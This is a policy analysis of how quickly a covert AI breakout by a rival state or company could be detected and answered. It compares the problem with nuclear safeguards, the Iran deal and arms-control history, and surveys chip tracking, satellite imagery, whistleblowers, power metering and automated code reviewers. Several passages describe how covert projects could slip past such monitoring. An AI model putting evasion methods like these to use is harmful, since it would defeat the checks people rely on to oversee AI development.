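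The IAEA partly makes up for this by assuming, in its conversion times, that the state has already built and tested the necessary plants and made all the other parts of the weapon. It allows longer detection goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary keeps the conversion times but drops the fixed goals from its list of safeguards concepts, because the agency now adapts its inspections to each state. According to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, the agency has in practice put more weight on whether a bomb's worth of material is missing than on finding out on time.

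The 2001 glossary also quantifies the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. When inspectors check a plant's accounts statistically, they aim for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity, depending on the case, and usually accept a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Testing 100 plants once a year would produce up to five false alarms. Testing five AI developers every month at the same false-alarm rate would produce about three a year, and someone would have to investigate each one before a rival acted on it.

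### A year's margin in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left time for a response. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, while reactor fuel usually contains 3–5% and bomb material about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Nuclear analysts call the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb its breakout time. Before the talks, Iran's was two to three months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), by a former US nuclear official, explains that American negotiators were instructed to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade. The year was meant to give other countries time to organise a response, according to a former White House official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

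The limits followed from a calculation of how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Producing that much weapons-grade material from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* estimates that each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges produces about one unit a year. The deal let Iran run 5,060 of them, so enriching enough for a bomb would take about a year.

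A stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten the breakout time, because most of the enrichment work comes early. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The deal therefore capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235.

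Critics got somewhat shorter times from different assumptions. The Washington Institute calculated that 6,500 centrifuges fed with natural uranium would take about nine months; at the same rate, 5,060 would take between eleven and twelve. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post, assumed that Iran would keep installing centrifuges during the breakout, so that it would have enough low-enriched uranium after seven months and need just under two more for the final stage. But nobody could get the time down to a few weeks without assuming a huge and visible effort. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that a four-week breakout from the permitted stock would take 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity, and Iran had installed only about 6,000 centrifuges in its fastest year.

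Inspectors were at the declared plants every day, so a breakout there would have left most of the year for a response. American officials thought a secret plant more likely, and the deal had a separate procedure for that. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work at a site, it first asked Iran to explain. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree. If they did not, a commission of the deal's eight parties had 7 days to decide by at least five votes, so that Iran, Russia and China could not together block an inspection. Iran then had 3 days to comply.

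Those 24 days are about 7% of a one-year window but more than a quarter of a three-month one. Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, whereas an AI developer could erase its logs in minutes. Access can also take much longer than the rules suggest. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran where it suspected past nuclear work. Nobody invoked the 24-day procedure, and Iran did not let inspectors in until August and September.

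The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. Albright and Burkhard estimated its breakout time at 3.8 months in February 2020. A US official estimated it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Iran had told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance, and inspectors reported them as they happened, so the detection lag was close to zero even as the breakout time shrank by a factor of about fifty.

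Going back to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. An AI company that returned to a pause after a breakout would likewise keep what it had discovered. Iran's breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had kept the deal, because the limits on centrifuges were to loosen over time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected it to be four months by year 13.

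For three years Iran was about a week away from having the material for a bomb, but it did not build one. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures what a country can do and is little evidence of what it intends. Iran would also have had to turn the material into a weapon, and before the war of June 2025, US intelligence thought it would need nine months to build one (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*). Iran's rivals therefore still had some time after the official margin had run out. Rivals might not have that extra time in an AI breakout, because B can put a new model to work almost as soon as it has trained it.

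Inspectors have seen much less of Iran's nuclear program since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let them back into the bombed plants in November 2026. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the IAEA had not inspected it at least ten months later. At that point the agency also did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (The National, 2026).

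### How long hidden programmes stayed hidden

Secret programmes have usually run for years before outsiders had proof. Some of the dates below are approximate, since governments seldom reveal when they first knew about a programme.

| Programme | Start | Detection | Public confirmation | Source of discovery | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943 | September 3, 1949 | September 23, 1949 | US aircraft collected radioactive debris five days after the first test | 6 years |
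| Soviet biological weapons, expanded after the 1972 ban | 1973 | October 1989 | 1992 | A defecting scientist | 16 years |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | A defector, and inspectors after the Gulf War | 9 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | By August 2002 | February 2003 | An exiled opposition group went public | About 2 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | By early 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence | Up to 3 years |
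| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Early 2007 | April 2008 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence | About 6 years |

Routine inspections uncovered none of these cases. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site in the 1980s and found nothing wrong at the declared facilities, while secret work went on elsewhere on the same site. The IAEA later obtained broader rights to look for undeclared activity. An embedded evaluator who sees only the work a developer discloses could miss hidden work in the same way.

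Suspicion often came well before proof. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States soon suspected that a weapons plant was the source. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Ten years passed before a defector described the weapons programme from the inside. By 2005 American analysts had noticed a building in Syria, but they could not tell what it was for.

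Several of these slow discoveries were still in time. Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor were discovered before they had produced anything that could go into a bomb, and the Gulf War stopped Iraq before it had one. A secret plant takes years to build, so a detection lag of two years, or even six, could be short enough. By contrast, the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test quickly and reliably but had no timely warning of it. Washington knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb but thought 1953 the most likely date, and the test came four years earlier. The successes depended more on the technology being slow than on intelligence being fast, which is a bad sign for detecting an AI breakout within months.

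The table may also flatter the watchers, because a programme that nobody ever found can't appear in it.

### False alarms and the worst case

Governments have also feared breakouts that were not happening. The United States began its own bomb project partly because it feared a German one, and learned only in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. This "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and the United States expanded its own missile force. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was lower.

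In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors got in nine months after the suspicion became public and found empty tunnels. Although late, the inspection preserved an agreement that the United States might otherwise have abandoned over a false report. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier, even though inspectors had returned and were asking for more time.

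Such cases support the argument in *Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), that good verification helps governments avoid worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that governments cannot ignore the worst case when so much is at stake. Fear of a surprise Soviet attack never left American planning. But uncertainty about a rival's abilities can also push governments into damaging choices.

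The IAEA's use of worst-case conversion times is consistent with this advice, because the agency uses them to decide how often to inspect and does not conclude from a missed inspection that a state is building a bomb. Monitors of an AI agreement could likewise schedule their checks as though a breakout took two months, and still require good evidence before calling an odd result a breach.

### Three inspections or seven

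How much evidence is enough is partly a political question. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the talks on banning all nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union saw inspectors as potential spies. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

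Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its success depended on the rock, the digging and any other signs the work left. Daley expects opponents of AI agreements to argue similarly, treating every conceivable way to cheat as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

He draws three warnings from this history. The first is Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections reveal secrets. The second is that better analysis makes this worse. A rival's AI might work out a laboratory's schedule of experiments just from records of when chips were busy, and it could reanalyze stored records later with stronger tools. The third is that how much verification is adequate depends more on politics than on technology. Together these can form a loop. A state that fears spying gives less access,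 which leaves doubt, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

Daley's test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that the inspected side can check that inspectors learned only whether it had complied. He says a system that finds a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied gives "information, not a warning", so he asks for evidence while the run is still going and a fast procedure to challenge suspicious activity. He also wants joint technical tests to start before the diplomacy does. Scientists took twenty years to prepare the monitoring system for the later test-ban treaty, and AI is developing too quickly to allow that much time.

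Daley's proposal has two gaps as a defence against a breakout. First, B could make a good deal of progress with many experiments that each stay below the threshold, and Daley notes that better algorithms or more computation at the time of use can add abilities without a new large run. Second, he concedes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no reason to join. Mutual warning is therefore easiest to agree on when neither side thinks a small lead would be decisive, which is also when late warning does the least harm.

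### Centrifuges, chips and software

The nuclear comparison fits AI hardware fairly well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Like centrifuges, these chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make the best ones. Large clusters also need power, cooling and networks, which are hard to hide. Civilian use does not by itself undermine the comparison, since centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

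The American defence research institute NIPP (2026) rejects the comparison with arms control because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. Panda and McKeon's distinction between two kinds of nuclear verification partly answers this objection. Treaties between rival states often count weapons, but IAEA safeguards monitor a useful civilian industry for signs of diversion to weapons, which is closer to what an inspector of data centers would do.

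Nuclear safeguards methods work much less well for software. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. An inspector can measure how far a uranium sample has been enriched, but no comparable measurement of a chip shows whether it was used to answer customers or to design the next model, unless the operator also reveals something about the work.

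AI also has no equivalent of the significant quantity, because nobody knows how much computation a decisive lead requires. The United States reportedly ran a set of Iranian-type centrifuges to check its estimates of Iran's breakout time, and competing estimates of that time under the deal differed by less than a factor of two. Estimates of the AI breakout window range from about five weeks to ten years, and no one can test them without automating AI research.

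A limit on chips would also loosen faster than Iran's limit on centrifuges. If software efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, training a model that takes twelve months today would take about five weeks on the same chips next year. At the lower estimate of 3.5-fold a year, it would take about three and a half months. An agreement that slowed research on algorithms would also slow these gains, but such research needs far less equipment than uranium enrichment and is much harder to detect.

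The IAEA's method still works if the parties can agree on a cautious estimate of the window. If the window is three months and a response takes two, monitors would have to check at least once a month and report almost immediately. A 24-day dispute over access would use up most of the remaining month. A government can avoid such disputes with its own companies by giving inspectors the right to walk in. This is one reason to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks, as LaRoche and Panda (2026) advise in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*.

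## How soon would another state's hidden AI project be found?

A state could secretly break an AI agreement by running a *covert project*, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. It could put the project in a data center its rivals didn't know about, which they would then have to find. It could also use a declared data center, one they already monitor, for research the agreement forbids, and rivals would then have to work out what the computers there were doing.

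A secret site has to stay fairly small, so a breakout there would probably be slow, and rivals might still find out in time even if the evidence took a year or two to arrive. A large declared site could support a fast breakout, so rivals would need monitoring that could detect it within days or weeks.

### Signs of a secret data center

The search usually starts with chips, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as easier to monitor than data and algorithms. If sales records showed where every chip went, a missing batch could give a warning before a secret site opened.

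Existing records fall well short of that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite US export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) The central estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, but indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000.

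Such evidence also emerges slowly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. When it published its findings in September 2026, the latest shipments were at least eight months old and the earliest more than two and a half years old. An intelligence agency could have spotted them sooner. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, whereas a single Singapore importer whose ultimate owners are unclear bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware over roughly the same years.

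Satellite images can give an earlier warning. Epoch AI uses them to see when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and install cooling equipment. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places every five days, and their images are free. Since large data centers open in stages over months or years, rivals could learn of one well before it was ready for a breakout, which would make the detection lag zero.

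Satellite images reveal a hidden data center only if somebody looks in the right place and recognises the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public information about data centers is often incomplete, and TechSpot reports that Epoch has found some that no database or news report mentioned. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* says Epoch's data is weakest for sites that use less than 100 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 70,000 of them. Governments have sharper satellites than Epoch and can also look for heat and new power lines, but they have to search a much larger area than the sites that companies announce.

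Epoch's November 2026 study of Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn once they know where to look. Epoch estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. According to TechSpot, capacity estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two. Even with an error that large, Horinger would have between 3.5% and 14% of Colossus 2's capacity, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it is much smaller.

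The images do not show what Horinger's chips are computing. Epoch says that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, outsiders may not know who uses it or how much. If the US government suspected a breakout at Horinger, it could estimate how fast the breakout might go, but would need other evidence to tell whether it had begun.

### People who know

Images and sales records can miss a small site, but the people who work there know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that states are not doing forbidden AI research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers secret data centers the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding them. A warning can arrive within days once someone decides to talk. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum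 for the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

How long that decision takes depends heavily on how many people know. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, the average wait for a first report is about ten weeks with 500 insiders and two years with 50. The 1% is only an assumption, and a state would choose loyal people and watch them closely, as the Soviet Union did when it hid its biological weapons programme for 16 years. Still, automation makes human sources less useful because fewer people need to know about the project. Scher points out that a covert project now needs both experts and chips, but may need only chips once AI can do the research.

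Until then, staff movements are a useful sign. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI development, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of them. An agency could notice if a group of well-known researchers changed jobs or stopped publishing at about the same time. In 1942 a Soviet physicist guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. An agency would probably need months to be confident of such a pattern, and many researchers at AI companies already publish very little.

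Intercepted messages can be faster. An order to start a training run may reveal a breach the same day, if an agency is already listening to the right people and recognises what it hears. If it is not listening, it may never find out. Intelligence work needs no permission from the other side, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that third parties find intelligence findings hard to check. A government might be sure of a violation but unable to persuade its allies without exposing a source. If it would not act without them, the detection lag would continue.

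An inspection could confirm or rule out a suspected project. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Inspectors must get access within 108 hours of arriving in the country, far less than the 24 days in the Iran deal. No government has used this right, so nobody knows whether a great power would respect it. Inspectors also need to know which site to visit, so they can only check a suspicion that came from somewhere else.

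### Forbidden research in a declared data center

When rivals already know the site, they can agree on much closer monitoring. Baker and colleagues look for ways to check rules on large-scale AI even when a state is determined to cheat. They divide the work into checking that the declared uses of chips are what the state says they are, checking that these uses account for all the computing at known sites, and checking that there are no hidden sites. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, and think any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself:

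1. security features built into the chips, which log what the chips do
2. network taps, which record the data that passes between chips
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Power meters alone can't show which program a chip is running, so in the third layer the operator also declares its jobs. Inspectors rerun samples of them on computers both sides trust, to check that the declarations are accurate and to learn how much computation each job needs. They then add up the computation for all the declared jobs and compare it with the total estimated from the meter readings. If the declared jobs would occupy 85,000 chips but the readings indicate that 100,000 were busy, the operator has to explain the other 15,000.

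Equipment of this kind could raise an alarm within hours or days because it records continuously, but most of it does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Their summary gives no estimate of how soon any layer would reveal a violation. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take one to two years to get the necessary monitoring equipment ready, according to Scott Alexander, who helped write its proposal. Two states that signed an agreement tomorrow would have to rely on people to detect violations for at least that long.

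MIRI's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is more hopeful about this interim period. It too finds that many of the best tools are not yet feasible, but argues that access can often replace them. Inspectors who are allowed to walk around a data center and talk to its engineers need fewer special devices. But they also see more secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

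Scher prefers automated checks at declared sites. An AI reviewer could read all the code and experiment logs and tell the inspectors only whether it had found forbidden work. Other software could screen the models' output for signs that they are doing research. Someone would have to prove that these checks covered every job and that the operator could not fool the reviewer. Resident inspectors are a simpler addition, and the US nuclear regulator has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that people with good access can still need months to measure a change in the pace of research.

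Scher's catalogue does not give detection times either. The times below are rough estimates based on how each signal arises, and they apply only if somebody is already collecting that signal.

| Signal | Secret data center | Declared data center | Likely time to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and accounting | Chips that no known site received | Chips missing from the site | Months to years from trade records; days to weeks if inspectors count chips |
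| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling and power lines | Expansion of the site, but not its use | Often months before the site opens, or not at all if it is small |
| Power use | A large load with no known customer | Use that does not match the declared jobs | Weeks to months from outside; hours or days with trusted meters |
| Staff movements | Experts change jobs or stop publishing | Few signs, since staff stay where they are | Months |
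| Human sources | A recruit, guard or engineer talks | An employee reports forbidden work | Days after the decision to talk, which may take years |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, purchases or messages between staff | The same | The same day, or never |
| Inspections | Confirmation of an existing suspicion | Regular checks of code, logs and chips | About a week with a right of access; much longer if the state objects |

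Both problems are easier if the rivals are two companies under one government. The government can demand chip invoices and electricity contracts, so a company would find it hard to hide a sizable secret site. Forbidden research at a known site is the more likely breach, and the government can install monitors there without first persuading a foreign power that they are not spying devices.

### Why research is harder to police than training

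An agreement could limit only large training runs, or also the research that makes training more efficient. Limits on training runs are much easier to verify. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A project of that size is hard to overlook and lasts long enough for monthly checks to catch it before it ends.

Research can require far less computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study in which his colleague Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Around half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or less than about 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform that many operations in about four days, using roughly as much electricity as nine American homes. Scher knows of no method that could reliably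 find every cluster of that size. Even at a declared site, measurement error could hide the research, because a 1% error in the total for 100,000 chips leaves 1,000 of them unaccounted for.

Violations of a research ban are also harder to define than violations of a training limit. A training limit can be a number of operations, which both sides can calculate, but a ban on research that advances frontier AI requires judging what an experiment might lead to. Scher does not try to define the boundary. One of his proposals is that researchers register their plans in advance, but he admits that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Rivals could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the rules, which would delay a response.

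Automating AI research makes a hidden project even harder to find, because inspectors would have to read what a model wrote to tell whether it was doing research or serving customers. A model can also do research on relatively few chips. One advantage of automation, according to Scher, is that people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

Most ideas do have to be tested at large scale, though, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable only show their benefit at large scale. A state that had found something in secret would want to test and use it on as many chips as possible, and the largest clusters would be the ones under inspection. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of large training runs for undeclared methods. This would reveal the research after the discovery but before the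 state could get the full benefit. It would not detect research by a state whose secret site was big enough for the training as well.

Inspectors could also test a country's models for unexplained improvements. If the rules forbid progress, an unexpected improvement would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of a violation. But inspectors can test only the models they are given.

Scher guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, although he calls the figure speculative. Fear of prosecution would slow companies and independent researchers, but not a secret project run by the government that enforces the law.

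### How much could a small hidden share achieve?

The most optimistic study is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 mainly as a policy recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centers where each side can send auditors. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centers too large to hide and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC should lead to most of the rest. He reports that the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

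A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence range) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This estimate covers what China could collect at the start, and rivals might still discover the project while it was running.

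The delay is long because the group thinks research depends heavily on computing power. Larsen's best guess in *Plan A* (2026) is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would be 36 times slower. A takeoff that would take the leaders six months would take the hidden project 18 years, or between 6 and 32 years across Larsen's range. Research confined to Horinger would go about eight times slower than at Colossus 2.

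With that much time, even poor detection can be good enough. For the project with 50 insiders and an average wait of two years for the first report, rivals have about a 95% chance of responding in time if the window is six years and a response takes two months. If the same 50 people were running a breakout with a three-month window at a large declared site, the chance would be about 4%.

There are several reasons to doubt that the hidden project would be so slow. Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. The sixfold slowdown is a best guess, and he attributes most of its uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving. If the project stole a leading model or learned better methods from abroad, it would not have to repeat the leaders' work. The same reader asks what would stop the project from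 rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. And 1.5 million H100-equivalents is still several times the computing power of all the smuggled chips that Epoch could trace through 2025.

The date of the agreement matters most. In the same discussion, one of the scenario's authors says that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion, but that things look very good if it begins a year before AI fully automates coding. The group's newer forecasts put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the scenario's deal. If those forecasts are right, by the time of a 2029 agreement the hidden chips would be running AI systems that could do the research themselves, and rivals could not count on having a decade to find them.

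### Sabotage instead of inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose relying on threats rather than an agreement. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking it and if necessary by bombing its data centers. Each state, expecting this, would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position.

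Like a conditional commitment, the scheme needs timely detection. A nuclear state can respond after it has been attacked, because its submarines can still retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival's AI can defend itself or strike first. A state must therefore notice the bid, judge how far it has gone and know which computers to attack, all within the breakout window.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may be unable to detect a rival's breakthrough in time to act. Counting chips and data centers can miss an advance in algorithms, as DeepSeek's success with limited hardware suggested, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react. Mistakes in either direction are dangerous, because a state that misses the signs does nothing and one that misreads them may bomb a harmless data center and start a war.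 By contrast, a false alarm under a conditional commitment would only restart a race.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect observation. They say a serious bid for superintelligence would be hard to hide from foreign spies because it would involve large data centers and many people at companies with weak security. The original proposal also includes inspections, in which an AI system examines a site's code and reports only whether the site is developing destabilising capabilities. A state that could show it was not developing them would be less likely to be attacked by mistake.

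The reply is convincing for a large project at a company that foreign agencies have already penetrated. It is less convincing for a small secret site, because rivals must find the site before they can sabotage it, although its work may be slow enough to allow a long search. The hardest case is a known data center that switches quickly to automated research. Spies might steal the company's internal scores within days, but they would have to interpret them, and METR's team disagreed about similar data after weeks of talking to the people who produced it.

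Better security would make a hidden project even harder to find. AI companies are under pressure to protect their models from theft, and the same measures would shut out the spies whose reports deterrence depends on. *AI 2040* includes a similar threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, but in it all AI research is also public and each side's data centers are open to the other's auditors, so neither government has to depend on spies to know when to act.

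## Once a breakout is detected, how long does a response take?

Once A has good evidence that B has broken their agreement, A still has to respond effectively. States and companies have taken from ten days to more than six years to respond to a rival's breach or surprise.

### Iklé's question

While governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) pointed out in *After Detection—What?* that detection alone does not deter cheating. A state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage the other side from reacting, evade the reaction or tolerate it.

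*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé expected reactions to be weak. The injured country may have other long-term policies that matter more to it than punishing a breach that has already happened. Sanctions frighten cautious governments more than reckless ones, and they are hard to keep up. The world public soon forgets a violation, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

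Iklé also thought that the most natural response to a violation, restoring the situation that would have existed without an agreement, was a poor deterrent. His earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), argues that a cheater facing only this response gains if it isn't caught and is no worse off if it is. He wanted countries to go further and be visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race than before the agreement.

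A promise to resume AI research if a rival cheats is a restorative measure, and B would even keep its head start.

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which Anthropic cites as a success of verification, later became a good test of Iklé's argument. It banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American officials believed that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile as early as 2008. They raised the issue with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, which Russia denied. The Obama administration hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and save the treaty, the kind of competing policy Iklé had in mind. The United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, and its NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018. By then Russia had deployed several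 battalions of the missiles.

The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could test so soon because it had started preparing in 2017. The full response took more than six years from the first complaint, and Russia kept its missiles.

This was a slow-moving threat, so the United States could wait, while A might not be able to. But Iraq and North Korea, whose violations were more alarming, had also resisted about a decade of pressure when Roberts wrote. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Countries also lost interest in violations that did not endanger them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. An AI breakout might endanger everyone, which would make a coalition easier to build, but only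 among governments that believed in the danger.

### Four steps from evidence to effect

To respond, A has to confirm the evidence, agree with others that B's conduct is a breach, decide what to do, and do it. Confirmation here means a final check of evidence A already takes seriously, since a long audit would count as part of the detection lag.

A company might take one to three weeks to confirm a specific report, such as the date B put a new model to work. The review of OpenAI's monitoring system took three weeks with the company's cooperation. A state can be faster if its evidence is clear. On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and analysts identified them the next day. Convincing others takes longer. Roberts recalls that in the 1980s many American allies did not believe US claims that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical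 weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that allies may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

Agreeing that a breach has occurred can take the longest. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of arms control, complained that the debate over Soviet violations had sunk into quibbling about technical and legal trivia. A company that needs no one else's agreement can skip this step, but its rivals may then see its response as the first breach. The parties might settle a dispute over a dated event in days, but they could argue for months about whether a speed-up factor of 1.5 is within the rules.

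Companies can decide quickly, but their decisions do not always last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Staff and investors had revolted, and they could do the same if a board voted to resume a dangerous race or to stay out of one.

Google's response to ChatGPT gives some idea of how long a company needs to act. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google already had a suitable language model, but it took 68 days to announce its own chatbot, Bard, and a total of 111 days to open it to the public. If B were working at four times the ordinary speed, it would make more than 14 months of ordinary progress in 111 days.

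The Cuban crisis shows how fast a state can move. President Kennedy saw the evidence on October 16, announced a naval blockade on October 22 and put it into effect on October 24, ten days after the flight. He had warned publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, so his government did not have to debate whether the Soviet Union had crossed a line. Yet the blockade only kept out further weapons, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles already there only after another four days of bargaining.

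The company figures below are rough estimates, and they assume that someone is already working on the problem full time.

| Step | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the evidence | 1–3 weeks | 1 day (Cuba) to several weeks |
| Agreeing that it is a breach | Days to 4 weeks | No time (Cuba), up to 24 days (the access procedure in the Iran deal), or years (the missile treaty) |
| Deciding | Up to a week | 6 days (Cuba) to several months |
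| Acting | About a week with existing models; 3 months or more for a large training run | 2 days (Cuba) to years |
| Total | About 2 weeks to 5 months | 10 days to several years |

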